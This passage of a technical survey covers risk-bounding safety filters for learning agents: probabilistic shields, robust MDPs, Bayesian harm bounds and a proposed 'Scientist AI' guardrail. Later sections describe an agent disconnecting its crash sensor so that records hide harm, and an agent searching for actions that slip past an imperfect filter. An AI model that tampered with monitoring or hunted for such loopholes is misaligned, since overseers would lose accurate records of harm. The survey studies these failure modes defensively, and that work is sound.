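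variance of the risk ≈ (5/6)² × 0.00047 + 0.05² × 0.0198 ≈ 0.00038

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.019. Cantelli's inequality then gives an upper limit for any chosen confidence level C:

limit = mean + standard deviation × √(C/(1 − C))

At 90% confidence, the square root is 3 and the limit is about 0.10, compared with a true risk of 0.05. Cantelli's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, but only with the true mean and variance. Both are approximations here, so the limit is approximate too.

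Mitta and colleagues tested an agent that uses this limit to filter its actions. The agent had to cross a slippery bridge in a 20 × 20 grid, where 4% of moves went in the wrong direction. It looked two steps ahead, and if no action met the risk limit, it took the action with the lowest mean risk. The table gives averages over ten agents.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Unsafe endings | Successful crossings |
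|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Weak, overstates slipping | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| No filter, penalty only | – | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

With the uninformative prior, the stricter limit made the agent less safe. It reached an unacceptable state in about 28% of episodes, compared with 11% under the looser limit. Near danger, the agent estimated that every action carried a risk above 1%, so it chose the one with the lowest estimate. If the first action it tried did no harm, it kept choosing that action and never learned about the others. For example, one agent spent much of its time standing still beside a hazard until it slipped.

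The pessimistic prior produced fewer unsafe endings than the accurate one because it kept the agent one square further from the edge. This result depended on the task. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with the pessimistic prior and the 1% limit crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and had 14.5 unsafe endings.

### What the average model hides

Replacing each uncertain transition probability with its mean produces an average model. Moldovan and Abbeel show in their third counterexample that this model can make an unsafe policy look safe. Their agent believes two models are equally likely and repeats the same action. This policy is unsafe under that belief but safe in the average of the two models.

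For example, suppose a rover is at the bottom of a crater whose slope is equally likely to be firm, in which case every attempt to climb out succeeds, or loose, in which case every attempt fails. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so the rover gets out within ten attempts with probability 99.9%. Its real chance is 50%, however often it tries. The average model treats the attempts as independent, but a single failure shows that the slope is loose and that every later attempt will also fail.

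When an agent faces the same danger repeatedly, the average model errs on the side of caution by overestimating the risk. If a bridge is equally likely to be always fatal or always harmless, the average model predicts an almost certain crash within ten crossings, but the real probability is still 50%. Averaging is therefore most dangerous when an agent relies on having several chances to escape.

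Moldovan and Abbeel correct the average model by subtracting a penalty at each step. For every possible next state, they calculate how far the true probability is expected to fall short of its mean, counting any excess as zero, and add up the results. For the rover, the shortfall is 0.25 for getting out and 0.25 for staying in, so each attempt costs 0.5. The corrected chance v of ever getting out satisfies

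v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v, so v = 0

This is a valid but very loose lower bound on the true 50%. With half the penalty, the equation gives exactly 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found in their terrain experiments that the correction was about twice as large as necessary.

They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater. When they required a 98% chance of return in the corrected model, the rover covered more ground and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by more than twice as much. With the same requirement in the average model, it did as badly as with no constraint.

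### How errors grow with the number of steps

Total variation is a common measure of the distance between an estimated and a true distribution over next states. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the estimated crash risk on the bridge is 0.03 and the true risk is 0.02, the estimated probability of reaching the goal is also off by 0.01, so the total variation is 0.01.

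If the total variation distance between the true and estimated transition probabilities is at most η for every state and action, then for any policy the estimated risk within T steps differs from the true risk by at most Tη. The proof uses two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one in the true model and one in the estimated model. While they are together, we can draw their next states jointly so that they separate with probability at most η at each step, and therefore with probability at most Tη over T steps. If they never separate, either both reach an unacceptable state or neither does.

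The error can come close to this bound. If a machine fails with probability 0.00001 per step and the model assigns failure a probability of zero, the model underestimates the chance of failure over 1,000 steps by almost exactly 1 percentage point. Showing that failure is that rare would take about 300,000 trials without one.

For most models, the error in the estimated risk is smaller than the bound, because many errors in the transition probabilities don't affect the risk. Confusing two equally safe rooms makes no difference, and an error in a state the agent rarely visits makes little. If the robot estimates the chance of sliding at low speed as 0.04 instead of 0.05, its three-step risk on the slow route is off by 0.01, which is less than the bound of 0.03.

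### Letting the worst case decide

A robust MDP replaces each unknown distribution with a set of distributions, and the calculation uses the most dangerous distribution in each set. An interval MDP is a robust MDP in which each set is defined by an interval for each transition probability.

Building a shield from data takes four steps:

1. Count the transitions and calculate a confidence interval for each probability.
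2. For each state and action, form the set of all distributions that lie within these intervals and add up to 1.
3. Calculate the worst-case minimum risk of every state.
4. Compute the shield as if the worst case were true.

Step 3 changes the equation for the minimum long-run risk of a state that isn't already unacceptable:

β(s) = min over a, max over P in the set, of Σ P(s′|s,a) × β(s′)

The maximum risk is easy to find. Suppose an action has three possible next states with risks of 0, 0.05 and 1, and probability intervals of 0.70 to 0.90, 0.05 to 0.20 and 0.01 to 0.06. Giving each state its minimum probability uses up 0.76. As much as possible of the remaining 0.24 goes to the riskiest state, raising its probability to 0.06, and then to the second riskiest, raising its probability to 0.20. The safest state gets the rest, which brings its probability to 0.74. The worst-case risk is 0.06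 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.07. A program repeats this calculation for every state and action until the risks converge.

For the robot's bridge, suppose the crash frequency is exactly 2% at every sample size.

| Crossings | Crashes | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.023 |

If the risk limit is 0.03, the robot cannot leave the depot until the operator has recorded well over 1,000 crossings, even though the true risk meets the limit. Similarly, after 50 slides in 1,000 slow descents of the ramp, the worst-case risk is about 0.065, so a limit of 0.06 would rule out a route whose true risk is 0.05.

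As with known dynamics, the shield passes a risk budget on to the next states, but their average budget must now be no more than the current budget under every distribution in the set. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that if the sets contain the true probabilities, any policy that obeys the shield meets the risk limit in the real environment. At their chosen confidence level, this holds both during and after training. They also prove a bound on the reward lost because of the shield, which includes the error term Tη.

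Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016) had earlier proposed a simpler bound in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*. They add up the worst-case one-step risks of the actions along each path the policy might take. The long-run risk cannot exceed the largest of these totals. With 1,000 crossings, the bound for the bridge is 0.031, as before. For the ramp it is 1, because the path through the slide includes a step that certainly leads to a crash, and the bound doesn't account for how unlikely that path is. It therefore suits problems in which every step has only a small risk.

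### Two tests of shields from learned models

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested robust shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, the colour bomb grid and Pacman. Before training, they used a simulator to sample every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, and set the overall confidence to 95%. The simulator must be able to start from any state, but it only needs to model the parts of the environment that affect safety.

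They compared their robust shields with a shield computed from simple frequency estimates. That shield often earned good rewards but frequently exceeded the risk limit when samples were few. The robust shields stayed within the limit. With little data they earned much less, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples produced no shield, because even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the limit. With more data, their rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

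The safety measurements are weaker evidence than the proof. Each used 15 episodes for each of three training runs, and even 45 episodes without a failure would show only that the risk is below about 6%. They are enough to show that the frequency-based shield often fails.

Sampling every action is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would crash many times while collecting the data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to learn the probabilities while acting. The agent knows the transition graph, meaning which next states are possible for each action, but not how likely each one is. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its intervals for these probabilities and computes a new shield.

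The shield allows an action if the worst-case risk within the next 100 steps is at most 5%, assuming the safest choices afterwards. If no action passes, it allows those within 1 percentage point of the safest. It doesn't track risk already taken, so the total risk can exceed 5%. The agent ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and acts at random. Without these random steps, the shield can permanently block a safe action because the agent has never tried it. Brorholt and colleagues found that restricting exploration to allowed actions kept the agent from finding better routes in two of their five environments.

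Their default intervals have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. They also tried intervals that do, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, but these sometimes remained too wide to be useful. This is a particular problem with rare events. After 300 trials without the event, the upper limit of a standard 95% Hoeffding interval is still about 7.8%, compared with 1.2% for the exact interval, and it takes over 18,000 such trials to fall below 1%.

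The results, averaged over 100 repetitions, show how much the shield can reduce the agent's reward. In the gravity environment, the agent earns more by flying close to a gravity well that may pull it in.

| Agent in the gravity environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | 4.0% |

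The two shields allow about the same risk, so most of the difference of more than 11 points between them comes from not knowing the transition probabilities. Some of that effect may come from retraining, since the agent has to adapt whenever the shield changes.

In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. The adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes from 40.1% to 0% and the reward from 9.57 to 5.12. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it did not prevent the agent from taking the dangerous road. In the gravity environment, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

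The adaptive shield was less successful in an aircraft task, where the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The other aircraft moves at random, so learning its behaviour takes a lot of data, and the shield mostly used its fallback. The agent settled on a route that looked safe mainly because the agent had flown it often. Safer routes may have existed, but their intervals were still wide.

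### Transitions nobody knew were possible

The intervals account for uncertainty about the probabilities of transitions in the graph, but not about whether the graph is missing a transition. If the graph includes transitions from the bridge to both the goal and the crash, observing more crossings will narrow the interval for each probability. But if it omits the transition to the crash, every distribution in the set gives that transition probability zero, so the calculated risk of crashing from the bridge is zero even in the worst case.

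Without such a graph, counting can never prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the lower limits for the observed next states add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, they conclude, with a small chance of error, that no other next states are possible. Suppose the minimum is 0.02. After 300 crossings without a crash, the lower limit for reaching the goal is about 0.988, which exceeds 0.98, so the method would rule out a crash. A crash with a true probability of 0.001 would violate the assumption, and the method would probably miss it.

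Bayesian beliefs have a related problem. A next state that starts with α = 0 keeps a probability of 0 until the agent reaches it. Giving every state a positive α avoids this, but then the estimated risk depends on how many states the designer lists. With two possible next states and α = 1 for each, the mean crash risk after 300 crossings without a crash is 0.33%. Adding 398 harmless states that the robot never reaches, also with α = 1, lowers it to 0.14%.

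An operator can account for unforeseen outcomes by deciding before the test which outcomes count as normal and grouping all the rest as "other". If 300 trials produce only normal outcomes, the probability of "other" is below 1% with 95% confidence. This limit covers unforeseen outcomes only if they could have happened under the test conditions. The shield can use the limit only if the designer treats "other" as unacceptable, because nobody can calculate what would happen after such an outcome.

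### Learned predictors of risk

Counting transitions doesn't work when an agent almost never sees the same state twice, as with a robot whose state includes exact positions and speeds. A neural network can instead learn from experience to predict the future cost of each action. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) builds a shield from such a predictor, called a cost critic. The shield tracks a budget and, when the agent's choice would exceed it, mixes in enough of the action with the lowest predicted cost to stay within it.

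With a budget of 0.06 on the ramp and an accurate critic, the shield would again let the robot go fast 20% of the time. If the critic wrongly estimated the risk of "fast" as 0.06 instead of 0.10, the shield would allow it every time.

*PROSH* bounds the effect of such errors:

expected discounted cost ≤ budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

Here Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. The bound holds during training, but the margin can be very large. If γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the margin is 2. When a catastrophe costs 1 and can happen only once, the expected cost cannot exceed 1, so a margin of 2 guarantees nothing. A margin of 0.01 would require a Δ of 0.00005.

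Δ is also hard to measure, because the largest error may be in a state that the agent has never visited. The paper lists conditions under which Δ eventually shrinks to zero, such as tabular Q-learning with enough exploration, but an operator who has to decide today whether to start the robot still doesn't know Δ. The bound also applies to expected discounted cost, which understates distant dangers.

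In six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each, *PROSH* generally kept the average cost within the limit. In the two tasks where the robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, it had lower rewards than two standard methods, but those methods exceeded the limit. The limits were total costs of 5 or 10 per episode, so an agent could incur several units of cost and still stay within the limit. The experiments therefore show that the method can control frequent, minor violations, but they don't test it on catastrophes that happen once in thousands of runs.

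### Events too rare to sample

When a catastrophe is very rare, even a simulator may never produce one. Importance sampling makes the catastrophe more common in the simulation and corrects the estimate for the change. For example, a simulation might make the robot crash on half of its bridge crossings instead of 2%, and count each crash as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a crash. The estimate is still correct on average, and becomes precise after far fewer crossings. But the designer has to know which events to make more common and how much the simulation has changed their probabilities.

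That is difficult if the rare event is a strange decision by the agent. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that might, given a very unusual project description, propose something that causes large-scale harm. The usual way to look for such failures is to search for inputs that trigger them. If only one input in a trillion does, the search will probably find nothing, just as it would if none did.

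The proposed alternative is to calculate the probability from the structure of the neural network. A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's outputs, for example with a multivariate normal distribution. A second network, which detects catastrophic proposals, forms the last layers. The estimate of the risk is the probability that this second network outputs "catastrophe".

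In principle, this can detect risks too small to sample. Suppose a proposal is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1% of inputs. The probability of catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, if the features are independent, but 1% if they are always active together. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how the features are related, and ordinary data may contain no examples of the rare combinations that matter.

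The approximations have the same weakness, because the distribution for each layer is selected by its overall fit, which favors accuracy on typical inputs. A feature that matters only in catastrophic cases may contribute almost nothing to the fit, so the approximation can leave it out. The Alignment Research Center describes finding a better measure of fit as a major open question, and reports that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling baselines.

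The approach also needs a reliable detector of catastrophic proposals, which the researchers say they do not know how to build. They argue that a rough estimate of the probability of harm could still be useful, because it should be much higher for a system that sometimes chooses to cause harm than for one that could only do so by accident. A rough estimate would be enough to distinguish these two systems, but an operator with a limit of one in a million needs an estimate accurate enough to show whether a system exceeds that limit.

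## Bounding the probability of harm when several models fit the data

Confidence intervals describe each transition separately. An operator may instead have several complete models of the world that all fit the data but disagree about an action. Bengio and colleagues, whose graded definition of one-step risk appeared earlier, ask whether an action filter can bound the probability of harm under the true model without knowing which model is true.

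Suppose several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If an action is judged harmful only when most of the theories predict harm, the judgment may contradict the correct theory. The highest probability of harm that any of the theories predicts is a safer guide, because the true probability cannot be higher. But with many theories, at least one will predict disaster for almost any action, so the method also needs a rule for deciding which theories are plausible enough to count.

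### Theories and the harm event

A theory τ is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. In an MDP it includes the transition probabilities and the policy that collected the data. The prior P(τ) is the weight the theory has before any data. After data D, Bayes' rule gives its posterior:

P(τ|D) = P(τ) × P_τ(D) / Σ P(τ′) × P_τ′(D), summed over every theory τ′

P_τ(D) is the probability of the data D if theory τ is true. Each theory also gives a probability of harm, h(τ), for the state and action under consideration. The simplest choice for h(τ) is the one-step risk, calculated with the theory's transition probabilities.

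The harm event can also refer to later steps, because h(τ) may be any function of the theory, state, action and past observations. At the delivery robot's depot, the ramp has a one-step risk of 0 under a correct theory. If harm means a crash within three steps, given that the robot goes slowly on the ramp, the risk under the same theory is 0.05.

Each theory covers the whole future, so within a theory the slope is either firm on every attempt or loose on every attempt. Averaging the escape probabilities from the firm-slope and loose-slope theories therefore gives the correct 50% chance that the rover escapes the crater, which the average model did not.

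### Average risk and worst plausible risk

Suppose the robot comes to a new bridge and has two theories about it. Under theory A the bridge is sound, and under theory B it is weak.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of crossing | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.00098 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

If the two theories started with equal priors, about 18 crossings without a crash would produce these posteriors. The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 0.005. This is below a threshold of 1%, so the filter allows crossing, even though the risk is 20% if B is true.

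The average is the right figure for an operator who wants to know the chance of a crash given everything known so far. Bengio and colleagues instead want a guarantee that the risk under the true theory is below the threshold, whichever theory that turns out to be.

### The bound for independent data

The easier case is data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If there are countably many distinct theories and the true one has a positive prior, its posterior converges to 1. After enough observations, the true theory therefore always has the highest posterior.

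The filter looks for a cautious theory, the one with the highest value of posterior × risk. In the example this is B, so the filter uses a risk of 0.2 and rejects the crossing. To see why this works, write c for the cautious theory and t for the true one. Once t has the highest posterior,

P(t|D) × h(c) ≥ P(c|D) × h(c) ≥ P(t|D) × h(t)

The first inequality holds because t has the higher posterior, and the second because c maximises the product. Dividing by P(t|D) gives h(c) ≥ h(t), so the cautious theory's risk is at least the true risk.

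The weakness is that nobody knows when the true theory's product has become the largest. If B is true, there is about a 0.5% chance that the first 24 crossings all succeed, in which case A's product would be larger and the filter would estimate the risk at 0.001. Theories that predict nearly the same observations also take a long time to tell apart.

An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce independent data either. Bengio and colleagues suggest running a fixed policy many times and drawing transitions at random from the runs, but a filter for a learning agent needs a bound that holds even when the policy changes.

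### The bound for dependent data

With dependent data, the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1, because the agent may stop seeing data that distinguishes the theories. But the posterior is unlikely to fall very far, and the proof uses its inverse, W = 1/P(t|D).

Suppose the next observation is z. Let P_t(z) be its probability under the true theory, and let P_avg(z) be the average of its probabilities under all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by P_t(z)/P_avg(z), so

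new W = W × P_avg(z)/P_t(z)

Observations actually occur with probability P_t(z). The expected new value is therefore

E[new W] = Σ P_t(z) × W × P_avg(z)/P_t(z) = W × Σ P_avg(z) ≤ W

where both sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. P_t(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1.

We can check this with the bridge example. If the priors are equal and B is true, W starts at 2. A crash, with probability 0.2, lowers W to 1.005, and a safe crossing, with probability 0.8, raises it to about 2.249. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is still 2.

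W is thus a supermartingale, like the barrier functions that bounded long-run risk, and much the same argument applies. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. W starts at 1/P(t), where P(t) is the true theory's prior. Setting k = 1/δ gives the central result:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(t)

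Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share whose expected price never rises. If its price had more than a 5% chance of multiplying by 20, an investor could buy it, sell it if that happened, and expect a profit.

If B is true, the inequality gives at most a 4% chance that B's posterior ever falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The actual chance is a little under 2%. In other problems the bound is nearly tight. Suppose the true theory has a small prior, the first observation is a 1 with probability δ under that theory and with certainty under its only rival, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. Then, with probability δ, the agent sees a 1, and the true theory's posterior drops to just above δ times its prior and stays there.

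A first bound on harm follows directly. The true risk equals P(t|D) × h(t) divided by P(t|D). Replacing the numerator with the largest product of any theory, and the denominator with its lower limit, can only increase the result:

true risk ≤ max over τ of P(τ|D) × h(τ) / (δ × P(t))

For the new bridge, a prior of 0.5 on the true theory and δ = 0.05 give a bound of 0.004/0.025 = 0.16, so the filter rejects the crossing. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. If the true theory's prior were one in a million, the denominator would be 0.00000005, and the bound would exceed 1 for almost any action.

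### The plausible set

A stronger bound uses only a plausible set of theories, which excludes those that the data have made sufficiently unlikely. The theories are ranked from highest posterior to lowest, and a theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

Suppose the posteriors are 0.60, 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and α = 0.05. The third theory is included because its posterior is above the threshold of 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048. The fourth is below its threshold of 0.0495 and is excluded, as is the fifth. At α = 1 the set contains only the most likely theory. Lowering α adds more theories, but the set is finite as long as α is positive.

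The totals never exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is less than δ × P(t), the central result keeps the true theory in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case,

true risk ≤ max of h(τ) over the plausible set

This holds for every action and every time at once, so the operator doesn't have to divide δ among thousands of decisions.

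At α = 0.02, theory B needs a posterior of at least 0.02 × 1 to be in the set, and it just meets this threshold. The bound is therefore 0.2, and the filter rejects the crossing. But with δ = 0.05, α can take any value below 0.025. At α = 0.024, B drops out, the bound falls to 0.001 and the filter accepts. With the same evidence, the filter therefore permits the crossing at 95% confidence and rejects it at 96%, because a theory counts in full until its posterior falls below the threshold and is then ignored.

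The confidence level also limits how low a risk the filter can guarantee. If the filter allows only actions with a bound of at most ε, the risk within T steps is at most δ + Tε, where δ bounds the probability that misleading data exclude the true theory from the set. An operator who wants to prove that the total risk is below 1% cannot use δ = 0.05, however small ε is.

Choosing α is awkward because the condition depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. The operator picks α, and the guarantee covers every theory with a prior above α/δ. At α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.4, so the guarantee covers at most two theories. To cover a million equally likely theories with the same δ, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

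Statisticians use the same argument to build confidence sets without this difficulty. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) starts from the ratio of the true theory's prior to its posterior, which is W multiplied by that prior. A set built this way keeps each theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior, so the operator doesn't need to know the true theory's prior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a related method that compares how well each theory predicted the data with how well a running series of estimates did.

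With a flat prior over all crash probabilities, the ratio method gives an upper limit of 2.9% for the robot's original bridge after 300 crossings without a crash. The binomial limit was 1.0%, but it is valid only if the number of crossings is fixed in advance. The ratio method's limit is valid at every moment, so the operator can check it after each crossing and stop at any time.

The ratio method can be far too cautious with a large collection of theories, because it drops a theory only when the data are evidence against it. A bizarre theory with a prior of one in a billion stays in the set as long as it fits the data. Bengio and colleagues' plausible set excludes such a theory once α is well above one in a billion and more likely theories have most of the posterior probability.

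### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their filters on a bandit, a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. The bandit has 10 arms, and each episode lasts at most 25 steps.

At the start of an episode, the program draws a hidden string of ten binary digits and another such string for each arm. An arm's average reward is the number of positions in which its string and the hidden string both have a 1. The agent sees only the arms' strings. Each reward is the arm's average plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Pulling one arm also provides evidence about the others, because every arm's average depends on the same hidden string.

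The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many episodes. In a typical episode, pulling the best arm therefore causes an explosion about half the time. An arm's risk of explosion per pull is 1% or less only if its mean reward is at least 2.33 below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues designed the task this way to represent a conflict between profit and safety.

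The agent starts by giving all 1,024 possible hidden strings equal probability and updates these probabilities exactly after each reward. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards. Before each choice, one of four filters removes the arms whose estimated risk exceeds a limit, and if no arm is left, the episode ends without an explosion. The results cover 10,000 episodes for each setting.

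| Filter | Risk estimate | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Exact risk, using the hidden string | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | Average over the posterior | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths and usually less reward than the true theory at looser ones |
| Plausible set | Highest risk in the set | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, many deaths when α is near 1 |
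| Independent-data rule | Risk under the cautious theory | Few deaths and little reward |

Even the filter that uses the true model fails at a limit of 0.1, because 25 pulls with a risk of 0.1 each have about a 93% chance of causing an explosion. With the plausible set, raising α at first increases the reward because the agent can use better arms. At a limit of 0.1, raising α further reduces the reward because the agent dies too early to collect it.

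For intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, so the experiment gives little practical reason to prefer the plausible set at those settings. The guarantee doesn't apply there either, because each hidden string has a prior of 1/1,024. With that prior, α must be below 0.001 for any guarantee and below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. When α was near 0, the filter rejected almost every action.

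A separate test, with random choices and no filter, measured how often the highest risk estimate in the set was at least the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where overestimating the risk matters least.

The bandit also satisfies the assumptions by design. The true theory is always among the 1,024 candidates, the program can calculate every posterior exactly, and the agent has the correct definition of harm, a reward above the threshold. The experiment considers harm only at the next step.

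### When no theory is true

If the true theory has a prior of zero, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the operator considers only theories A and B, both incorrect, for the robot's original bridge, whose true risk is 0.02. Each safe crossing multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.25, and each crash divides them by 200. After 50 crossings with one crash, the odds in favour of A have grown by a factor of about 270. The plausible set shrinks to A alone, and the filter's risk estimate is 0.001, one-twentieth of the true risk.

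Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that best predict the data as a whole. In this example, the closest theory greatly understates the danger. Sometimes the posterior never settles. If a coin is fair and the only theories are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

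*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum draft about this bound, argues that the assumption is circular. To confirm that one of the theories is correct in every respect relevant to harm, an operator would have to solve much of the problem the bound was meant to solve.

One reply is to include so many theories that the truth is almost certainly among them, such as every theory that a computer program can express. This makes the assumption far more believable, but each theory gets a very small prior. If every extra bit of description halves a theory's prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10^−301, and α has to be smaller still. The operator can answer the charge of circularity this way, but the filter then has to consider an enormous number of theories. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations, like the stories people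 tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

The proofs also require the set of theories to be countable. A crash probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so under a flat prior each value has a prior probability of zero. The operator can use a grid of, say, 1,000 values instead, but the true value will probably lie between two of them. Confidence sets based on likelihood ratios don't require the true value to have a positive prior probability.

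### When caution forbids almost everything

Some theories differ from the truth only in cases the agent has never seen. One might match the true theory on every crossing so far but predict a crash when the robot first carries a blue parcel. Both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at the ratio of their priors. If the blue-parcel theory has a high enough prior, it remains in the plausible set until somebody tries a blue parcel, which the filter blocks.

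Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as their first open problem. They ask whether one can limit how far the filter overestimates harm, and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

Overcaution can also have a purely logical cause. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers filters on the output of a language model that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a rule, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would therefore not always prevent overcaution. The paper notes that this result does not show how often filters make such errors in practice.

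### Computing the posterior

A program can check the bandit's 1,024 theories one by one, but with 100 binary digits instead of ten, there would be about 10^30 theories, too many to check this way. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate posteriors quickly and using a similar method to search for cautious theories. They acknowledge that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

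Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computation, without unlimited data. More computing power would then make the filter safer, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe it increases the danger. However, an operator with fixed computing power still has to know how large the error is today.

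The error matters most when the agent searches for actions that pass the filter. If the filter wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous actions and the agent proposes 1,000 such actions, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep an agent from learning such loopholes, but do not answer the question.

A conditional probability is also undefined when the estimator assigns zero probability to the scenario it is conditional on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the filter reject any question whose premise has a probability below a small threshold, especially if harm could result. This avoids the undefined case by making the filter still more cautious.

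### Harm and recorded harm

The data contain records of harm, which may differ from the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H means that harm occurred with one in which H means that harm was recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. Even perfectly accurate records therefore cannot show that the first theory is correct.

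Suppose the robot has a crash sensor and can disconnect it before crossing the bridge. Under the recorded-harm theory, this action has a risk of 0, because nothing will record a crash. Under the real-harm theory, the risk is 0.02, or 1 if disconnecting the sensor counts as harm. With a posterior of 0.995 on recorded harm and 0.005 on real harm, the average risk is at most 0.005, so the action passes a 1% threshold. But with α = 0.001, the plausible set contains both theories and the filter rejects the action.

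After the robot disconnects the sensor, the data start to favour the wrong theory. If the robot then makes ten trips over a bridge that fails half the time, the sensor still produces ten clean records. These records make the real-harm theory about 1,000 times less likely relative to its rival, which can exclude it from the plausible set.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a filter can try to prevent the first act of tampering. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to be in the set until the recording first fails. The filter can then reject the tampering, provided that it counts as harmful under the real-harm theory. This is an advantage over the average, but it requires the real-harm theory to have enough prior weight and to predict that a particular action would interfere with the sensor.

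### Follow-up work at LawZero

Several of these researchers work at LawZero, an organisation in Montréal that is developing what it calls a Scientist AI. LawZero plans to train a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own, and to use it to filter the actions of other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present a formal argument for the safety of such a system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

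Their filter estimates the probability p of a harmful event both if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold.

This scale emphasises relative increases in small risks. Raising a risk from 30% to 33% adds 0.14 to the log-odds, while raising one from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would allow the first increase and block the second. The scale suits catastrophes that are normally very rare, but it can allow large absolute increases when the risk is already high.

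The filter also uses a single posterior, so it averages over theories and no longer looks for the most dangerous plausible one. If the new bridge had an average risk of 0.5% and staying put had a risk of 0.4%, the log-odds would rise by only 0.22, and a threshold of 0.5 would allow the crossing. Averaging avoids the difficult search for a cautious theory but loses the guarantee about the true risk. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their safety result is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question. They still assume that a correct model is among the candidates, and defend this by allowing models written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length.

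Their main theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to let a harmful plan through. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction, before training begins, of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

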